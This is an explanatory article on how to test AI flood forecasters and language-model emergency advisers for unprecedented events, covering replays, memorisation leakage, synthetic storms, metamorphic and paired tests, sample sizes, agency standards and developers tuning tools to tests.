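If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. DisastQA has no such penalty, so a model that admitted ignorance would rank lower than if it had guessed.

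*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested whether 20 language models would decline to answer questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at it on average. A carefully written instruction helped but did not remove the problem. Models have changed a lot since 2025, so the 24% figure may no longer hold.

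This research is a reason for caution about flood advice, but it measures a different skill. A false premise or missing detail can be detected from the question itself. By contrast, "How high will the river rise tonight?" looks complete, and the forecast attached to it may look ordinary even when conditions are outside the forecasting tool's training data. To detect this, the language model needs information about that data and has to assess whether tonight's conditions resemble it.

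None of DisastQA, DisasterResponseGPT, the triage study and AbstentionBench tested whether a model would question a plausible forecast for an unprecedented flood. A high score on any of them is therefore no reason to trust a language model to flag such a forecast. Declining to answer would not be enough anyway, because a manager still needs gauge readings and precautions, and a test that rewards only refusal would give a model no credit for providing them.

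## How can this behaviour be tested before a disaster?

Testers need an event outside the tool's training data to check whether the tool recognises it, and a known outcome to compare with the tool's warning and advice. Such real events are scarce, and a language model's training data may include accounts of them. Testers can also use artificial storms, altered inputs and exercises with emergency managers. Each method exists in some form, but a test of a flood adviser that combines them is only a proposal.

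| Method | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a past disaster | Weather and river models rerun on past events | A flood replay for a language-model adviser that has not read about the flood |
| Artificial extremes | Hurricanes and heatwaves created in atmospheric models | Using them to test a decision-support tool |
| Altered inputs | River models given heavier rain than fell | An adviser given heavier rain, with scores for its warning and advice |
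| Exercises | Simulated evacuations developed with a university's emergency team | Managers' decisions compared with and without an out-of-record warning |
| Live trial | A trial of an AI rain model, planned for Beijing's 2027 flood season | A live trial that scores out-of-record warnings |

### Replaying past disasters

A replay gives the tool only the information that was available at each hour of a past event. A forecasting model's training data must end before the event, and the model must start from the analysis that forecasters had at the time, not from a reanalysis. Testers should release gauge readings with their original delays and fix the scoring rules before they run the tool.

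In a replay of the Zhengzhou flood, the tool would receive the national forecast of 150 mm on the morning of 20 July 2021, along with the records that nearby stations had broken the day before. Its warning would count as timely only if it left time to evacuate the hill towns before 13:00, when the deadliest two hours there began. The replays should also include days when forecasters expected a disaster and none came, because otherwise a tool that always warns would get a perfect score.

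Replays work poorly for language models, whose training text includes accounts of what happened. Even a faint memory can distort the result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a partly remembered outcome as

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Suppose a model that remembers how a past event turned out forecasts H + w(Y − H), where H is the probability it would have given without that memory, Y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and w is how far memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 to 1. Memory then lowers the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, if the model would have given a flood a 10% chance without memory, and the flood came, its Brier score would have been 0.81. If w is 0.5, the model gives 55% and scores 0.20, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get if w were 1.

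In this model, the distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered well. Famous disasters meet both conditions, so replaying Zhengzhou is one of the worst ways to test a language model, although it is a good test for a weather model trained on data to 2018.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably keep later information out of its answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are valid for a given date. Another common check is to compare a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie made this kind of comparison with five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after training ended. None of the models could have memorised an answer,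 yet four of them did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period close to the end of their training, and this can produce the same pattern in the scores as leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie conclude that testers need an outside reference, such as a comparable model that could not have been trained on the outcomes. For Zhengzhou, the reference model's training would have to end before July 2021, so we would learn little from it about today's AI advisers.

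The test materials can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search restricted to earlier dates that still returned an article on the mechanics of the US Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The model under test should therefore get a fixed folder of documents, with no live search. If every replayed day ended in disaster, the model can also guess the outcome just from being asked about that day.

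Testers can measure how much a model remembers about past events by asking about them without supplying any evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company and a date, and asks which way the share price moved. A model that has never seen data from that date should decline to answer, so a confident answer suggests that it remembers the outcome. For a flood, testers could name the city and the day, supply no forecast, and ask how much rain fell.

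### Disguised and invented cities

Changing the city's name and the date can hide the event, but the evidence from finance is mixed. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) replaced share names and dates with aliases, and ten "attackers" trying to identify them recovered both the name and the date in at most 1.5% of cases. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models were given news with the company names masked and still picked the right company from four candidates in 62–74% of cases. Guessing from the amount of news about each candidate would have been right 28% of the time.

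The two tasks differ in difficulty, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The first test also gave models mostly numbers, while the second gave them news, in which a drug approval or a store count can identify a company. A flood file can likewise reveal its city even if testers change the name, since 201.9 mm of rain in an hour and a flooded metro in a Chinese city identify Zhengzhou.

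Removing more details makes the event harder to recognise but also makes the test less useful. Wu, Yang and colleagues found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) that language models predicted credit downgrades significantly better from the original texts than from anonymised ones. They attribute the difference to lost information rather than to the models remembering the outcome. Anonymising a flood would similarly remove details an adviser needs, such as the terrain, the drainage and the height of the levees.

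An invented city avoids this trade-off because testers can describe it in full and no news report about it exists, but it has to be physically coherent. Testers could start with the terrain of a little-known river basin, add an invented storm and calculate the flood with a physics-based simulator that the tool under test does not use. They should still check whether a model can identify the original basin. The simulator can also be wrong, so its result is only a reference for scoring.

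Live tests question models about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so they avoid memorisation altogether. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes several. Such tests would be slow for record floods. At the rate calculated earlier, about 14 new records a year across a network of 1,000 gauges, collecting 60 would take more than four years, and longer if one storm broke several of them.

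### Making storms that never happened

Artificial extremes can supply test cases faster. StormGen can generate heavy-rain cases for southeast Texas. For hurricanes, Hakim and Agrawal developed the Gray Swan Factory, which searches for a small change to a real storm's starting conditions that would have produced a disaster.

They used NeuralGCM, whose calculations can run backwards to show how each starting value affects the result. They chose a point near Sandy's landfall and a time 48 hours ahead, then adjusted the starting conditions 1,000 times to reduce

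J = (z − g)² + α × (change to the start) + β × (jump in the first hour)

Here z is the forecast air pressure at the chosen point, and g is a very low target pressure. The second term penalises large departures from the observed starting temperatures. The third penalises sudden adjustments at the beginning of the forecast, which are a sign that the altered starting conditions contain noise. The weights α and β set the strength of these two penalties.

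The unaltered forecast took Hurricane Fiona to Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. The altered forecast turned it west towards the mid-Atlantic coast, as Sandy had, with a central pressure of 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding atmosphere, especially to a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane. The same method produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

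The strength of the artificial storm depends partly on how strictly the researchers penalise changes. With a penalty five times as strict, Fiona's pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. Because a tester can make the storm more extreme by loosening the penalty, its strength needs a separate check.

To check the result, Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered start in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, which gave 927 and 929 hPa in nearly the same place. The storm was still deeper than Sandy, but by 11 hPa instead of 21. They also compared the trough with weather-balloon measurements going back to the early 1960s. Its coldest air reached −22 °C, while the record lows for that date and hour at two stations in Virginia were −21 °C and −20 °C. The storm therefore needed a trough at or slightly beyond the limit of past observations.

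These checks make the storm plausible, but they don't show that it could happen. The model's grid cells are about 300 km wide, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona's central pressure was about 930–935 hPa during those two days, while the unaltered forecast mostly had 985–990. Nobody has yet rerun the altered starting conditions in a high-resolution physics-based model. The method also doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size, none produced anything close to the artificial storm. Such a storm can be used to test whether a tool detects an unfamiliar hurricane path, but not to estimate how many people live in the danger zone.

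Rare-event sampling gives probabilities. Lancelin and colleagues used AI forecasts to choose which runs of the PlaSim climate model to copy. They did this every five days, slightly changing the surface pressure in each copy so that it would develop differently. Copying makes heatwaves artificially common, so each run has a weight that corrects for this. If 40 of 400 final runs pass a temperature threshold and each has a weight of 0.01, the estimated probability is 40 × 0.01/400, or 0.1%.

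There is also stronger reason here to think the heatwaves are physically realistic, because PlaSim's equations produce every one. Lancelin and colleagues compared average weather maps for heatwaves in France rarer than once in 100 years with maps from 50,000 ordinary runs. In both, high pressure sat over the British Isles three days before the heat and then moved east. Maps from only 400 ordinary runs contained a false pattern north of Scandinavia.

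However, this shows agreement only with PlaSim, not with the real atmosphere. Tests have shown the method to be accurate only for heat, although its developers expect it to work for rain and cyclones. Before using an artificial storm from either method, testers should rerun it in a detailed physics-based model and compare its ingredients with observations. Even then, they should describe the result only as plausible.

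### Changing one input at a time

Testers can learn a lot about a tool without inventing a whole storm. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then check whether the output changes as expected. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, did this by adding 10% to the rain in river models:

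ΔQ = Q(1.1P, T) − Q(P, T)

One test is to change the rainfall or temperature given to a river-flow model and check whether the predicted flow responds as expected. More rain, for example, should generally increase the flow. The machine-learning models tested this way fitted past flows better than the traditional ones, but their responses sometimes contradicted expectations, and whether the predicted flow rose or fell could depend on the training data. A good fit to past flows therefore did not guarantee a sensible response to new conditions.

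The method depends on experts knowing what should happen, and their knowledge is least certain for an unprecedented event. Reichert and colleagues reduce the risk of relying on a mistaken expectation by testing several kinds of model. If the results from all of them differ from the experts' expectations in the same way, either the models share a fault or the experts have missed something.

The closest precedent for testing a flood adviser is a study by Baste and colleagues of the ceiling on river flows predicted by neural networks. They took 201 very wet days in 25 Swiss catchments and replaced the rain with amounts that have return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. In the event with the most runoff in each catchment, rain rose by an average of 43% from the 50-year to the 300-year level. The LSTM's predicted flow rose by only 25%, while the hybrid model's rose by 48%. In the three strongest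 cases, 39% more rain raised the LSTM's predicted flow by just 6%. The researchers left temperature and sunshine unchanged, and chose days that were already very wet to limit the mismatch with the added rain.

### A paired test for a flood adviser

Testers can apply the same idea to an adviser's warnings and recommendations. In an invented city, for example, the highest daily rainfall in the tool's 70 years of data is 190 mm. The city's east bank floods when the river reaches 7 m. An evacuation takes four hours, and in past floods the river has risen by at most half a metre an hour, so the plan is to start evacuating at 5 m.

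The adviser receives the same city, plan and population each time, while the forecast rain varies from 0.8 to 3 times the record. The top of that range is realistic, since Zhengzhou's station once received 3.3 times its previous daily record. The adviser also receives a neural network's forecast of the river's peak, which is close to the highest value the network can output. Only the testers see the reference peak, which comes from a physics-based simulator. All the figures in the table are invented.

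| Case | Forecast rain | Network's peak | Reference peak | What a good tool reports | What it advises for the east bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the record | 152 mm | 3.8 m | 3.9 m | Rain and river are within the range of the data | Follow the normal plan |
| Equal to the record | 190 mm | 4.6 m | 4.7 m | The data contain only one day this wet | Follow the normal plan, with more frequent gauge checks |
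| 1.5 times the record | 285 mm | 6.1 m | 7.6 m | Rain is 95 mm beyond the data, and the river forecast is probably too low | Prepare now and evacuate if the river passes 5 m |
| 3 times the record | 570 mm | 6.3 m | 11.0 m | The river forecast is unusable, because twice the rain of the previous case raised it by only 0.2 m | Evacuate now |
| Ordinary values, unfamiliar combination | 110 mm, with a full reservoir and a very high tide | 3.0 m | 7.2 m | Each value is familiar, but the data never contain all three together, and the forecast may be too low | Ask about reservoir releases, prepare now and evacuate if the river passes 5 m |
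| 1.5 times the record, with a better river model | 285 mm | 7.5 m | 7.6 m | Rain will break the local record, but the model did well in tests on similar storms elsewhere | Evacuate on the forecast |

The rain is equally extreme in the third and last rows, but only one of the river models is unreliable. A tool that gives the same warning in both cases has detected that the rain broke the record but has not assessed its own forecast.

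If rainfall reaches three times the record, even the 5 m trigger is unsafe, because the assumed rate of rise comes from past floods. The river could then rise from 5 to 7 m in less than four hours. A good adviser should detect that the rainfall is outside the range of the emergency plan's data as well as its own training data.

The testers should present each case in a separate session and in random order, so that the pattern of increasing rain cannot affect the advice. Because a language model's answers vary, they should repeat every case and change the wording. They should also add cases just below and just above the record. An increase from 189 to 191 mm should not turn calm advice into advice to evacuate, and more rain should never lead to weaker precautions unless something else has changed.

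Five measures then describe the result:

- Detection is the share of cases outside the data in which the tool issues an out-of-record warning.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the other cases in which it issues one.
- Lead time is the time between the warning and the flood. A warning five hours before the east bank floods leaves one hour to spare, while a warning three hours before is a miss for this purpose.
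- Direction of error compares the tool's "too low" or "too high" with the reference. Some cases should have forecasts that are too high, or a tool could succeed by always answering "too low".
- The quality of the advice is the cost of following it in the reference flood.

The last measure can use the earlier costs of 1 for an evacuation and 50 for a flood without one. In a test with 100 ordinary storms and one flood that the river network underestimates, a tool that always advises evacuation has a total cost of 101, although it never misses the flood. A tool that always advises staying has a total cost of 50, and one that always gives the right advice has a total cost of 1. The ranking of the two bad tools depends on the assumed costs and the number of ordinary storms, so an agency should set both before the test. If the tool also states probabilities, testers can apply proper scoring rules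 across all cases.

### How many events are enough?

A tool that catches every event in a small test may still have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, it has a (1 − m)ⁿ chance of catching all n independent events. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

| Independent events, all detected | Miss rate that remains possible |
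|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

With one miss in 60, a true miss rate of nearly 8% remains possible.

The events have to be independent. Sixty gauges in one storm, or 60 runs of a language model on one scenario, do not count as 60 events. The limit applies only to the kind of events tested. Sixty artificial hurricanes from one weather model can support a claim about other storms from that model, but real hurricanes may differ in ways the model cannot represent.

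Testing for false alarms takes a much larger sample, because ordinary days are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces many of them. In the earlier example, half of a detector's alarms would be correct only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 10,500. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 31,500 independent ordinary forecasts without a false alarm. One city with four forecasts a day would need over 21 years to produce them. Testers can use archived forecasts from many cities, though forecasts for neighbouring cities or successive days will not be fully independent.

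Small tests are much better at exposing faults than at proving safety. If an adviser recommends weaker precautions when the rain doubles, one clear case is enough to send it back to the developers. A few good replays cannot give equal confidence that it is safe. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adds that success in a case study is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a physics-based one, because nothing in the AI model's design guarantees that it will follow the same physical rules next time.

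### Exercises that measure decisions

A correct warning is useful only if it leads to a better decision. A timed exercise could reveal whether people rely too much on the system under time pressure, which a questionnaire about whether a message is clear will not show. *DisasterLex* (2026) also raises the risk of such overreliance on its own tool for analysing disaster data.

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) recommend starting with scenarios that people can check against reality. From May 2024 to August 2025, they worked with a university's emergency team, which distrusted simulations at first, to simulate evacuations from a graduation ceremony. The simulation eventually had 13,000 language-model agents playing members of the crowd. It influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans, although the researchers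 did not treat it as a prediction of what a crowd would do.

An exercise to test an out-of-record warning could follow that advice. The first session would use a flood that the managers remember, so they could compare the tool's output with their agency's after-action report on what worked and what failed. The second would use an invented flood beyond the city's records. The organisers would randomly assign teams to receive the forecast alone, the forecast with a vague notice of low confidence, or a full warning with the likely direction of error and recommended actions.

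The organisers should record when each team closes the tunnel, orders an evacuation, checks a gauge or calls an expert, then calculate the cost of those decisions in the reference flood. They should record actions because a warning doesn't help a team that can repeat it but leaves the tunnel open. Some sessions should include a false warning, and others a bad forecast with no warning, to test whether teams rely on the tool too much. Another group could work without the tool, since it may pass every technical test and still not improve on what experienced managers already do.

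Such exercises need many teams to measure an effect. Suppose 40% of teams with only a forecast would close the tunnel in time, and 70% of teams with the full warning would. The organisers would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this large difference at the usual 5% significance level. An exercise with five teams is still worth holding because it can reveal confusing wording or an unanswered phone number.

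### What weather agencies require

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and water, considers rigorous testing essential before AI products are used operationally. Its *Artificial intelligence* page warns that AI models may perform less well in rare events and in conditions unlike their training data, and says human experts are responsible for evaluating the output. But WMO's expert groups are still developing ways to compare AI and physics-based systems, and the page doesn't specify how well a model must perform in tests for unprecedented events.

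More detailed standards may follow. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes a workshop of more than 200 experts, after which researchers agreed on a joint plan for testing both kinds of model. The plan covers extremes, tropical cyclones, physical consistency and the problem of using the same data for training and testing. ECMWF's page on the project lists guidance on assessing forecast quality as a key result. This work concerns weather models, not the advice a tool gives an emergency manager. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* says AI advisers must be thoroughly tested to be useful, but it doesn't set out a test.

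China has moved further towards formal rules. Its regulation on AI weather services took effect on 1 June 2025, and the China Meteorological Administration's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated* (2025) calls it the first legal standard of its kind among WMO members. In April 2026, China began a programme that will set up standardised evaluation to move AI models into operational use, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026).

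Beijing has published specific targets for one project, a model that forecasts heavy rain and storms up to six hours ahead. According to Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2026年度AI+气象“揭榜挂帅”专项榜单*, the model must achieve a threat score of at least 0.2 for rain of 20 mm an hour or more in the first three hours. The threat score is

TS = hits/(hits + misses + false alarms)

A model that forecasts as many heavy-rain events as occur would score 0.2 if it correctly forecast one in three. For rain of at least 50 mm an hour, the model being tested must score 10% better than the current system. In at least 70% of weather events, professional forecasters must also rank it first among the products they use. The developers must install it by the end of May 2027, and it will then run through the flood season from June to September.

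The live season and the forecasters' ranking are useful because neither depends only on past data. But the highest rainfall threshold is a quarter of what fell on Zhengzhou in its worst hour, and one summer may contain no record-breaking storm. The targets also do not require the model to flag rain beyond its training data, so a model could meet all of them and still give no sign that its forecast was unreliable in a storm like Zhengzhou's.

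Until a standard is accepted, an emergency agency could write its own conditions into the purchase contract. The developer would disclose the training record and any known ceiling, and an independent group would run the paired test and the replays. The tool would then run in the background for at least one flood season, with its advice recorded but not used. The agency should repeat the tests whenever the tool or its inputs change, since new starting analyses alone made ECMWF's first AI model less accurate. A high benchmark score cannot replace these tests. *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests how language models plan disaster work, describes its results as a diagnosis of weaknesses, not as evidence that a system is ready for use.

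### Can developers tune a tool to the test?

Developers can tune a model to any published test. Bröcker and colleagues warn that standard test data can encourage overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of the test instead of the general skill. They add that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, for example by choosing the variables and periods that look best. Many AI models pose a further problem because they are trained on the same scores that evaluators later use. According to WMO's account of the workshop, some scores encourage forecasts that are too smooth, while others lead to forecasts of too much rain.

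A developer could pass part of the paired test with one line of code that prints a warning whenever forecast rain exceeds the record. The tool would then warn at 1.5 and 3 times the record without assessing anything. But it would miss the unfamiliar combination and give a false alarm for the river model that had done well on similar storms. Including cases where extreme weather and unreliable forecasts don't occur together makes this shortcut much less effective.

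Testers can also keep the cases secret and replace them after each round. The method behind the Gray Swan Factory could help supply new cases, since it can start from many different hurricanes. An independent body should choose the cases, and the agency should see every result, including those from failed versions.

Keeping the test secret is not enough if developers can retry without limit. A tool that misses 5% of events on average has about a 5% chance of detecting all 60 in a test. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions to 20 fresh tests, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is about 61%. The agency could then buy a version that passed by luck. It should limit the number of attempts or require the successful version to pass a second test.

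Tuning a tool to the test is desirable if training on thousands of artificial storms makes it better at recognising real ones. Bröcker and colleagues caution that synthetic data can also introduce biases or worsen performance elsewhere, so testers should recheck the tool on ordinary days after such training. They should also hold back some storms simulated by a different physical model, because a tool may learn to recognise one simulator's hurricanes without learning anything useful about real ones.
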